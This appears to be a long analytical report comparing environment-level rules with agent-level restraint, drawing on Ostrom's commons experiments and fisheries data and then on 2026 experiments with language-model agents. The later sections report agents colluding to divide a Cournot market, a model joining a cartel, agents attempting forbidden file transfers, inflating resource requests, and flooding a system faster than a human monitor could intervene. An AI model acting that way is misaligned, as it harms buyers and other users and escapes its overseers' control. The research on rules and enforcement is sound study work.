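| Suspension | What future access is worth to the agent | Breaches, and whether a banned agent has returned |
| Licence | Which precautions reduce harm | Whether the agent has them, at entry and later |

Weitzman argues that setting the right price takes the same information about costs and benefits as setting the right quantity, contrary to the common belief that a price requires less. The agents often have that information and may have reason to distort it.

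The tools differ most in what has to be observed afterwards. A charge requires measuring an amount, while a cap requires only checking whether the rule was met. In Weitzman's example, an open-pit mine pollutes nearby streams. Nobody can measure what seeps into the ground, so nobody can tax it accurately, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed equipment to prevent it. Deception by AI agents is similarly hard to measure. A platform can hardly charge a selling agent for each false impression it creates, but it can refuse to publish a listing that lacks the manufacturer's specifications.

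## What happened when people relied on rules instead of restraint?

People have shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals for centuries, so we have a long record to compare with the theory. In that record, restraint alone has seldom lasted. Many rules failed too, often because nobody could enforce them.

### Promises and punishments

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) on laboratory groups that could make promises, punish one another, or do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the experiments' design and results.

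Eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put each token into an activity with a fixed return or into a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the resource, but self-interested players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total. This is the four-agent example with more players. Apart from a scale factor, a player who puts in x_i tokens gains x_i(72 − X) over the fixed return, where X is the group's total. The group gains 36 × 36 = 1,296 at the optimum but only 64 × 8 = 512 at the Nash equilibrium, about 39% of the possible gain.

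Players with 25 tokens could do much more damage than players with 10. Together they could put in 200, and the resource pays less than the fixed return once the total passes 72. Ostrom compares players with 10 tokens to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws, and players with 25 to farmers with chain saws. The table gives the results for 25 tokens.

| What players could do | Share of possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
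|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punish without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote for their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives lower figures for some of these conditions, including −3% for groups that could neither talk nor punish, but the ranking before costs is the same.

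Players could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They mostly fined those who had put the most into the resource, but some who had been fined took revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. When players could not talk, punishment reduced overuse but cost so much that groups ended up with less than if they could not punish at all.

Talking worked better than punishment, even though nothing enforced the promises and each player's choice stayed anonymous. An unenforced promise is a form of restraint by the agent itself, so restraint beat punishment in this comparison. Information alone was not enough. When another experimenter, Moir, told players the best strategy, their behaviour changed for only one round. Players who talked could also agree on a plan and scold whoever broke it, with remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed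 upon".

Players kept these promises less reliably when they had more tokens, and so more temptation to break them. With 10 tokens each, talking before every round raised the groups' share of the possible gain from 34% to 99%. With 25 tokens each, the share reached only 73%, and players broke their agreements 13% of the time.

The poor result for punishment alone is weak evidence against environment-level rules in general. Players could fine one another but had no limit to enforce, and each player decided who deserved a fine. This did not test a cap enforced by an impartial inspector. Punishment became far more useful once a group had discussed how much to take, probably because everyone then knew what counted as a breach.

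The groups that designed their own fines did best. Six groups of experienced players could choose whether to have fines, and four did. Those four captured 93% of the possible gain and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups without such an agreement captured 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. Six groups are too few to show whether the fines caused this difference or whether groups that can agree on fines are simply more cooperative.

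In a later experiment by Ostrom and others, players steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens. Communication again did more good than penalties, as the title of *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) indicates.

### Rules that users make and enforce

In the field, Ostrom found more reason to doubt restraint on its own. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examines shared resources that communities had managed successfully for a long time, including mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The users knew one another and valued their reputations, but these were "insufficient by themselves to produce stable cooperative behavior over the long run". Every one of these communities also put effort into monitoring and sanctions. Ostrom identified eight design principles that they tended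 to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules on taking from the resource and contributing to its upkeep suit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users, or they answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the breach.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
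7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules.
8. In larger systems, several layers of organisation share these tasks.

The users do most of the enforcement themselves, and well-chosen rules make this easy. If farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will notice if the farmer before them takes too long. Spanish irrigation guards kept part of the fines they imposed, and Japanese village inspectors kept the sake that offenders had to hand over.

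The first penalties were so small that many would probably fail the deterrence condition in the previous section. Ostrom explains their success with what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Most users are willing to obey as long as others do, but nobody wants to be the only one obeying. An offender who is fined, even slightly, learns that breaches are detected and that other people are therefore probably complying. Repeat offenders faced larger penalties and eventually banishment.

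This arrangement could survive a lot of rule-breaking. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly cut wood against the rules, and witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy. Although the rules went unenforced, the villagers limited what they stole, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, another village, a drought made stealing water so tempting that people could no longer rely on restraint, so all the adult men, including the guards, patrolled the dikes together every night.

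Rules imposed from outside often did worse. According to Ostrom, many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Villagers' own rules lost their legal standing, but governments lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice anyone could use the resources. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, Lam found that farmers' crude structures of mud, stones and sticks supported more intensive cropping and higher yields than modern concrete and iron ones run by national agencies.

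This record suggests that rules work better when they are backed by monitoring and consequences than when they are only written down. It is less clear how much each design principle contributes, since Ostrom derived them mainly from successful cases. The book also compares these cases with failed or fragile institutions in Turkey, Sri Lanka, California and Nova Scotia, but case studies cannot separate the effect of, for example, graduated penalties from the effect of a small and stable village.

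Rules that users make for themselves also protect mainly those users. Four sellers who agreed on a sales quota, monitored one another's sales and fined anyone who exceeded the quota would satisfy several of Ostrom's principles, and they would also be an effective cartel. A small fine and a quick way to settle disputes might have kept the vending-machine cartel in the Harvard experiment together, at the customers' expense.

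### Dividing up the catch

A cap on the total catch can protect fish without removing the incentive to race for them. If the fleet is allowed to land 40 tonnes, each boat owner wants to catch as much as possible before the fleet reaches the limit. Owners may then spend too much on speed and lobby for a higher cap. Catch shares give each holder a right to a fixed fraction of the total, so holders have less reason to hurry. If the fishery is well managed, the shares become more valuable, which gives holders a reason to accept limits now.

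*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared fisheries with and without catch shares, using data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them used individual transferable quotas, a tradable form of catch share. A fishery counted as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries met this definition in 2003. The proportion was about half as high among fisheries with catch shares as among the rest.

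This comparison alone proves little, because fisheries did not adopt catch shares at random. If healthier fisheries were more likely to adopt them, catch shares would look effective even if they did nothing. They could also look less effective than they were, because later adopters came from a pool that contained more and more collapsed fisheries.

Costello and colleagues tried to get around the problem in three ways. First, they limited the comparison to ecosystems or types of fish in which some fisheries had adopted catch shares. Second, they used each fishery's ecosystem, genus or species to estimate how likely it was to adopt catch shares, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had similar estimates, a method called propensity-score matching. Third, they compared each fishery with itself before and after adoption, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between fisheries.

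In the matched comparisons, the rate of collapse was about 7 percentage points lower among fisheries with catch shares. Each additional year with shares lowered it by a further 0.4 to 0.5 points, which roughly cancelled the yearly rise of 0.5 points in other fisheries. The yearly effect is better evidence than the 7-point gap, because the gap could have existed from the start if healthier fisheries were the ones that adopted shares. The before-and-after comparisons suggested even larger benefits. Before catch shares spread in the late 1970s, the fisheries that would later adopt them were heading towards collapse like the others.

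These methods still can't rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time as catch shares. A government that introduces shares may also hire better scientists or police its waters more strictly. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of dividing up a cap from the benefit of having one, because the comparison group includes all kinds of fisheries without catch shares. The evidence therefore supports combining a scientific limit, individual rights and enough enforcement to make both effective.

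Costello and colleagues also estimated that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003. This estimate is much less certain because it assumes that catch shares would have worked equally well everywhere, but the fisheries that adopted them were concentrated in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues warn that a reform has to suit a fishery's ecological, economic and social circumstances.

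The rate of collapse also does not show who is still fishing. In the earlier example of tradable caps, trading raised the total payoff, but only two of the four agents kept using the resource. The owners of the other two were paid for their allowances. But a crew that lost its work when the boat's owner sold up might get nothing, and a newcomer would have to buy a right that the original owners received for free. So even if the way a government first hands out the shares does not affect the fish stock, it matters a great deal for fairness.

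### Traders that bid at random

The strongest case for relying on rules rather than the qualities of agents comes from a simulated market. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) used programs that chose prices at random in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. The programs did not seek profit, remember anything or learn. A budget rule stopped buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. Under this rule, the programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

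A small hypothetical market shows how the budget rule helps. Two buyers value a good at 100 and 30, two sellers can supply it at a cost of 20 and 90, and each wants to trade one unit. The total gain is highest, at 80, if the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 20 and the other two stay out. Buyers and sellers meet at random, name random prices between 0 and 100, and trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Without a budget rule, everybody eventually trades and the total gain is (100 + 30) − (20 + 90) = 20, a quarter of the maximum. With the rule, the buyer at 100 and the seller at 20 trade first about 85% of the time, and the average gain is about 71, or 89% of the maximum.

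The size of this benefit depends on supply and demand, and here specifically on the values and costs of the traders who ought to stay out. If the second buyer values the good at 60 and the second seller's cost is 70, traders without a budget rule already get 70 of the possible 80 in gains. The rule raises this only to about 76. With the rule, the wrong pairs trade first 44% of the time, but this mistake reduces the gains by only 10 instead of 60. Gode and Sunder (1997) examine this effect in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* and accept that the shape of supply and demand matters as well as the market's rules.

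Critics have also found that prices in the original simulations did not really settle at the competitive level. Prices matter because an efficient market can still divide its gains very unequally. In the small market, the seller at 20 might sell to the buyer at 100 for 25 or for 95, and the total gain would be 80 either way. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) accepts that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but not others.

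A more basic objection is that the budget rule is a very simple form of agent-level restraint rather than a market rule. An auction can check whether a buyer has enough money, but normally not what the good is worth to that buyer. If a buyer who values the good at 30 has 100 in its account, an ordinary auction would let it bid 90. The programs avoided such bids because the experimenters had assigned their values and restricted their bids accordingly. In a real market, this restriction would usually have to be built into the agent.

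Random traders also can't lie about a product, form a cartel or search for a loophole. The result is therefore good evidence that rules can make up for a lack of intelligence, but little evidence that rules can control intelligent agents that want to get around them. The learning algorithms in Calvano's simulated market were a harder test, and they came to overcharge despite that market's rules.

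The market was also easy to regulate because each trade affected only the buyer and seller. When actions affect others too, random behaviour does less well even under a good rule. If the four agents in the shared-resource example each take a random amount between 0 and their cap of 10, on average they take 20 units in total and earn about 1,167, or 73% of the optimum. The cap prevents overuse, but it relies on the agents' self-interest to bring use up to the optimal 40.

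### What carries over to AI agents

The tendency to overuse a shared resource carries over to software. Ostrom describes simulations in which Peter Deadman programmed simple agents with rules of thumb like those the human players had reported. One rule was to put more tokens into the resource whenever its last return had beaten the fixed return. In the same game, these agents had no greed or any other human motive, yet they overused the resource about as much as people had, and their returns rose and fell in the same kind of cycle.

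Some of the remedies carry over to software agents better than others. Software agents can act so quickly that a group may exhaust a resource before anyone objects. In Anthropic's test, the agents flooded a system with requests too quickly for a human monitor to issue a warning. However, where requests pass through a single system, a computer can count them all and block any that exceed a cap. Monitoring how much each agent takes should then take even less effort than watching how much water a neighbour draws from a canal.

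Ostrom's small penalties are riskier to rely on when the agents are copies of one model. They work in human communities because most people comply at any given time, leaving only a few offenders to deal with. A thousand copies of one model may all find the same reason to break a rule at the same time. But a developer can also correct every copy by correcting the model, which a village can't do with its farmers.

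Easily created identities are a more serious problem for penalties that increase with each offence. Suppose an agent gains 225 from each breach, and the penalty is 50 for the first and 300 for the second. An agent with a permanent identity loses 75 by offending again, but one that returns under a new name each time gains 175 from every breach. Catch shares are less vulnerable to this because access depends on holding a share, and a new identity doesn't come with one. A platform could likewise allot computing power to verified owners and let them divide it among as many agents as they liked.

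The community behind a lasting commons is the hardest part to reproduce among AI agents. The rules of such commons tend to admit people who live nearby permanently and will need the resource in future. Villagers gain respect for catching offenders, who lose respect when caught. An AI agent may exist for an hour and has no neighbours whose opinion will affect it later. But its owner may do business on the same platform for years, so owners are better placed than agents to make the rules, watch one another and build reputations. The platform would also have to give customers a say, or the owners might use these powers to run a cartel.

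## What happens when rules and instructions are tested on the same AI agents?

In each of several experiments in 2026, researchers kept the AI models and the task the same and changed only the rules or the instructions. Their results seem to conflict. In a simulated market, a written ban on collusion hardly changed the agents' behaviour, while fines changed it a lot. In a test with confidential files, a written instruction prevented breaches as completely as a program that blocked them. In a third experiment, the safest rule for one model was the most dangerous for several others.

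### A written ban and a ladder of fines

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues published a test of their governance graph in a companion paper led by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov. They used a market that Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had designed for *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms sell two products, A and B. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each can make up to 100 units a round. The firms choose how much of each product to make, and the price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale. This is Cournot competition, as in the earlier example of the four sellers.

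Each firm is run by a language-model agent that is instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agent sees up to thirty rounds of past quantities, prices and profits and keeps its own notes, but it cannot communicate with its rival. Pierucci and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Every pairing played fifteen runs in each of three conditions (no governance, a written ban and enforcement), for 90 runs per condition.

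The written ban was a notice in each agent's prompt that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the products between the firms and restricting output. It warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions, but a firm that ignored the ban faced no consequences.

With enforcement, an ordinary program checked the firms' quantities every round. It looked for firms that changed their output in the same direction at once, firms whose quantities stayed close together for several rounds, products that one firm dominated, and firms that concentrated on one product. If the evidence passed a threshold, the firm received a warning with no fine. If the pattern continued, the firm was fined 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, such as a five-round ban on producing anything.

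Warnings and suspensions also expired, and two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that lowered the fine by one step. A firm got no relief while a product remained too concentrated, which in this market meant that one firm sold more than about 77% of it. Before every round, both firms received a notice with their own standing, their rival's standing and how to recover, including advice to diversify across products.

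Pierucci and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

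Reading the penalties was not enough to make the agents obey. Over the 90 runs with enforcement, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the runs had at least one of these. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. In this market, two firms that each took one product and charged the monopoly price would earn $1,800 a round each, $356 more than in competition. The lowest fine was $630, so by the deterrence condition, a firm that weighed the fines against the extra profit should have stopped dividing the market once the warnings ran out, provided the program caught it in more than about 56% of rounds. The average of almost five fines a run suggests that many agents adjusted only after paying, or kept paying.

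### Did the buyers gain?

The collusion score depends on two measures. The first is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for each product, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. The second is the coefficient of variation of each firm's output, which is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. The score rises as these measures exceed their values in the Nash equilibrium.

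Firms specialise somewhat even in that equilibrium, because each can make one product more cheaply. Each sells 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. But a firm that makes more than about 5.3 times as much of one product as of the other receives the score for severe collusion, regardless of prices. The table below applies the score to four possible outcomes. Buyers gain Q²/4 from buying Q units of a product at the market price.

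| Sales of each product | Total | Price | Buyers' gain | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper producer 46.7, other firm 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,344 | 0 |
| Cheaper producer 80, other firm 5 | 85 | $57.50 | $1,806 | 4 |
| Cheaper producer 60, other firm 0 | 60 | $70.00 | $900 | 4 |
| Each firm 30 | 60 | $70.00 | $900 | 0 |

The row with sales of 80 and 5 describes roughly what happened in eight of ten runs when Lin and colleagues first tested GPT-4o. It counts as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less than they would in the competitive equilibrium and each firm earns $1,437.50 instead of $1,444. In the last row, the firms charge the monopoly price and share both markets equally, but the score shows no evidence of collusion. The enforcement program might have detected that their quantities stayed close together, but it would have detected the same pattern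 in two honest firms of similar size.

Market division can hurt buyers, which is why competition authorities treat agreements to divide a market as illegal. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that its rival had abandoned product A and that the price had jumped to $72.50. But firms in an efficient market also make mostly what they can produce cheaply. If the two firms moved from the Nash equilibrium to an equal split of each product, as the notices encouraged, prices would not change and production would cost $200 more per round. A later version of Lin and colleagues' paper measures harm to consumers separately from market division. Pierucci and colleagues don't report prices or consumer gains, so their experiment doesn't show whether buyers benefited.

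Their profit figures do not settle the question. They report a "profit excess" of 26.6 for ungoverned firms, which they calculated by dividing the profit from a whole run by the equilibrium profit from a single round ($2,889 for both firms together) and subtracting 1. A fair comparison would use the same number of rounds on both sides. The ungoverned total of $79,829 is 11% above the equilibrium profit for 25 rounds, but 8% below it for 30 rounds and 45% below it for the 50 rounds that Lin and colleagues used. The ungoverned firms therefore earned more than competitors would have only if the runs were short.

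Profits fell by $13,014 under enforcement, partly because of fines. If the average fine was 35% to 100% of a firm's equilibrium profit for one round, fines would account for $2,400 to $6,900 of the fall. The rest could come from lower prices, which help buyers, or from firms making more of the product that costs them more to make, with no benefit to anyone.

The program also penalised firms for the same concentration and specialisation that the score measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language-model agents change a measured behaviour when they are fined for it, but much weaker evidence that the underlying harm fell. The comparison with the ban was also somewhat uneven, because Pierucci and colleagues chose the enforcement scheme's settings by screening several candidates for their effect on severe collusion, whereas the ban was a single fixed text.

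### An instruction that worked as well as a guard

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results of POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. The study has 5,280 episodes, including 2,304 in the main experiment. In each episode of the main experiment, a planning agent working for an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to finish the job. One specialist works at Alpha and another works at a different organisation, which may receive the file only if the transfer is approved or the sensitive material is removed with authorisation.

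The forbidden route is worth 10 points. The internal route is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on how much pressure the experiment applies. The agent can also ask for approval to use the outside specialist, a route worth 9. Ordinary software checks whether the agent broke the rule, so the results do not depend on another model's assessment. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each faced 96 scenarios under each of six arrangements, for 384 episodes per arrangement.

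| Arrangement | Breaches in 384 episodes | Tasks completed without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short instruction | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that relies on an alterable record | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that relies on the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

With no rule, the breach rate rose from zero at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. The detailed instruction and the better guard both eliminated breaches at every level. Agents with the detailed instruction never attempted a breach, but agents facing the better guard attempted one in 51 episodes, slightly more than the 46 in which agents with no rule committed one. The guard blocked breaches but did not make agents less inclined to try, perhaps because a blocked attempt had almost no consequences for the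 agent. It kept control after a block and could choose another route, and in 44 of the 51 episodes it finished the task properly.

The weaker guard checked a record of permissions that could change during ordinary work, even though the original restriction still applied. All 22 of its failures occurred in scenarios designed to expose this weakness, 18 with DeepSeek and four with Mistral. An enforced rule can therefore do worse than a good instruction if its enforcement relies on the wrong information.

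Neither zero proves perfect safety. With no breaches in 384 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean thousands of breaches in a system that handles a million files. When Abdullah X reworded the same tasks, the detailed instruction allowed breaches in 1.7% of episodes and the better guard allowed none. On a set of difficult cases with three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction and the guard each prevented every breach, while the breach rate with no rule was 40.3%.

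The experiment also doesn't closely resemble competition between agents. Only the planning agent made decisions, since the software marked the task as complete once a suitable specialist had the file. And the rule protected the organisation that the agent worked for. An agent that reliably protects its own employer's secrets might be less careful with a competitor's interests.

### Four agents and a shared computer

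Another part of POLIS is more like the shared-resource example. Four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each agent sees what all four tasks need and how valuable each one is, then requests an amount. If the requests add up to more than 100, the system scales them all down in proportion.

In some episodes the system also capped each request at 30 units. Abdullah X compared agents that knew this number with agents that did not. The cap was the same in both cases, but knowing it made some agents ask for more than they needed. Among agents that wanted to maximise their own principal's payoff and needed fewer than 30 units, the number of requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 of 256 when the cap was hidden to 7 when it was visible. Among agents that wanted to maximise total welfare, it rose from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence that told agents to treat 30 as a ceiling and ask only for what the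 task required reduced both numbers to zero. The effect of the visible cap is small, but it shows that agents can treat a limit as a suggested amount.

An unplanned finding was that, with no cap, groups of GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the computer at 99.7% efficiency when each agent pursued its own principal's payoff, but at only 82.5% when each pursued total welfare. Some agents in the welfare groups reasoned that they should request enough for the whole system. For example, if the tasks need 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and the agent that needs 40 asks for 100 on everyone's behalf, requests total 160. The system then gives that agent 62.5 units, which is more than it can use, and gives the others 18.75, 12.5 and 6.25, which is less than they need.

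Environment-level rules corrected most of this. When agents had the welfare goal, efficiency rose to 95.8% under a hidden cap and 96.8% under a congestion charge. Abdullah X found the pattern only after the main analysis, in one model and 24 simulated situations, and treats it as a hypothesis. If it holds up, it differs from the altruists' trap described earlier, because these agents misunderstood what acting for the group required, while the altruists correctly judged the effect of their own moves.

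### The safest rule depends on the model

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the agents and the task fixed and changed only the rule about who bears the loss when a group fails, so the experiment does not compare rules with instructions. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them, divided in various ways. Over three rounds, they can contribute to a common fund that has to reach a target. If the fund is still short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated. After an earlier round, depending on the rule, the group loses nobody, a random agent, the agent that most of them vote against, the poorest agent or the richest agent. Elimination stands for real consequences such as losing computing power or being shut down.

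Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, covering 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
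| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

The rules differ by only one clause, yet the gap between each model's best and worst rule is between 22 and 58 percentage points. Eliminating the richest worked best for Gemini 3 Pro but worst for four other models. When nobody faced elimination before the end, five models never failed, while the two most advanced models often did.

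The table also shows how much the figures vary between models under the same rule, from 31 points (random elimination) to 68 points (the vote). The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rule, although the exact ranges depend on which five rules and seven models Chen included.

Each rule failed for a different reason. Under the vote, GPT-5.1 agents kept their resources as bargaining power and in failed games contributed only 5% of the target in the first round. When the richest agent was at risk, GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to avoid being the richest, and eliminating the richest removed resources that the group needed. When the poorest was at risk, the others could sacrifice it. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach the target together, but one that gives generously in the first round may become the poorest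 if the fund falls short, so both have a reason to wait. If nobody contributes, the agent with 1 unit is eliminated, and the other two can still fund the target later.

Eliminating the poorest was the only rule that did badly almost everywhere. It was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 situations for any model, and it removed the agent with the fewest resources in 30% to 87% of games. A rule-maker could reasonably reject it without testing. Chen's results don't show that any other rule is safe to adopt untested, and she proposes a certification procedure for each combination of rule and model.

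In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) found a similar pattern in market trading. Four buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of market rules, with the same values, costs and instructions about payoffs. On average, they captured 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system collected all the offers and matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, but only 56.4% when buyers and sellers were paired at random to bargain. The central system was best for three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in a double auction, where it captured 81.4% of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured only 35.2% in the double auction, compared with 100% under the central system.

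These double auctions captured 71.5% on average, far less than Gode and Sunder's random traders managed. However, the auctions differed because Chupilkin's agents could act only once in each trading period. The rules also affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. In both cases, the agents who set the prices offered such generous terms that the other side got most of the gains.

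In *House Rules*, agents played poker for a skill rating and could buy code from one another in a marketplace. With the cooperative prompt unchanged, removing public reviews cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5. Making code free for buyers, while still crediting sellers, raised the number to 32. Agents would be expected to buy more when code is free, and more trade is not necessarily better. The effect of reviews is more informative because it suggests that the cooperative prompt did little for trade unless agents could also find out whom to buy from.

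### Why one instruction failed and another worked

The Cournot experiment and POLIS conflict less than they appear to, because their written rules required very different things. An agent could check its plan against the POLIS instruction, which concerned a single identifiable act, sending a restricted file to another organisation. The instruction also gave the agent alternatives: use the internal specialist, ask for approval or remove the sensitive material with authorisation.

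The ban in the Cournot market gave no such test. It prohibited specialising in one product while leaving the other to the rival, but it also told each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. Even in the competitive equilibrium, a firm makes 1.75 times as much of its cheaper product as of the other. The notice did not specify how much specialisation counted as market division, so an agent could have sincerely tried to comply and still received a high collusion score.

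*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares two instructions more cleanly, both written in the prompt and neither enforced. It examines agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, which can cause harm later. Telling agents to send their requests only to an administrator left the rate of harm about the same, at around 45%. The second instruction, unlike the first, limited the action that caused the harm, by telling agents to edit only what their own task required. This eliminated the favours, and the agents still completed every task for the owners of the resources.

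The temptation to break the rules also differed. In POLIS, an agent that asked for approval gave up only 1 point out of 10, whereas a firm in the Cournot market could raise its profit by about 25% through successful market division. The firms also had many more chances to discover this. A POLIS episode lasted at most six actions, but the firms played round after round, kept notes on which strategies had been profitable, and had instructions to explore different strategies until they found the most profitable one. Each round's results could therefore make them less likely to follow the notice, which stayed the same throughout.

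The evidence is consistent with the claim that an instruction works when it names a specific act and the agent gives up little by obeying it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no single experiment has varied these features one at a time while testing both an instruction and an enforced rule. It would be wrong to conclude more broadly from the Cournot result that written instructions do not work, or from POLIS that they are enough.

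### What agents learn from enforcement

Enforcement changed what the Cournot agents knew as well as what they earned. Firms with only the written ban read the same general text every round, while firms under enforcement were told whether their recent conduct had counted as a breach, how many more rounds without a breach they needed and that they should diversify. These notices are much better guidance than the ban, even for an agent that doesn't mind losing money. Pierucci and colleagues didn't test the notices without the fines, so their results don't show how much of the fall in collusion came from each.

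POLIS has a similar difficulty because its two arrangements differed in both the information they gave agents and the way they enforced the rule. The detailed instruction explained that ordinary changes to a file do not lift its restriction, while the description of the weaker guard identified the record the guard would check. Abdullah X therefore warns against treating the result, 0 breaches against 22, as a simple comparison of language and code.

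Chen shows that information alone can have a strong effect. In a single-round version of her game, the rule eliminated the poorest agent if the group missed its contribution target. When the prompt included this information, GPT-5.1 groups lost their poorest member in 81% of games. When Chen deleted only the sentence that identified the victim, the figure fell to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% of the target to 129%. The payoffs were identical, so the deleted sentence had encouraged the agents to sacrifice someone.

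The improvement did not last when the game had three rounds. Once agents saw who had been eliminated, they usually worked out the hidden rule, and the poorest still lost in 65% of games, compared with 87% when the prompt named the victim. In the same three-round game, Chen also replaced the agents' standard goal, to survive and become the richest, with a cooperative one. This reduced the poorest agent's losses from 87% to 68% of games. Changing the agents' instructions therefore helped about as much as changing the text of the rule to hide the victim's identity, but neither solved the problem.

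Designers of shared environments therefore need to test how a rule is announced as well as the rule itself. A notice that explains how to comply may have some of the same effect as a fine, but one that identifies a vulnerable agent or states how much everyone is allowed to take may encourage the conduct the rule was supposed to prevent.

### Prompts are not training

In the Cournot experiment and POLIS, agent-level alignment meant text in the prompt, which is the easiest form to implement and probably the weakest. The agents had whatever general training their developers had given them, but nobody had trained them to compete fairly in a Cournot market or to respect restrictions on files. The failure of the written ban is therefore evidence against relying on written instructions, but not evidence that a model trained to avoid collusion would also have colluded.

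Some evidence suggests that such a model would behave differently. In the vending-machine tests, Claude Opus 5 joined a cartel in every game, while its successor decided against colluding each time it considered doing so. Chen's results also show that models can behave very differently under the same rule. However, their developers were not trying to improve their conduct in her game, so the results show that behaviour depends on the agent, but not that anyone can reliably train an agent to behave well.

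*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes an attempt to align agents directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a score determines which behaviour becomes more common. The agents practise in simulated markets, and the score rewards them for taking account of their effects on the whole market. The aim is to prevent price wars that push prices below cost and frauds in which one seller operates many false identities. This training changes the agents but not the market's incentives, so it is the kind of alignment that the comparisons above leave out. A fair comparison would put trained and untrained agents into the same market, each with and without enforcement, and measure what happens to buyers.

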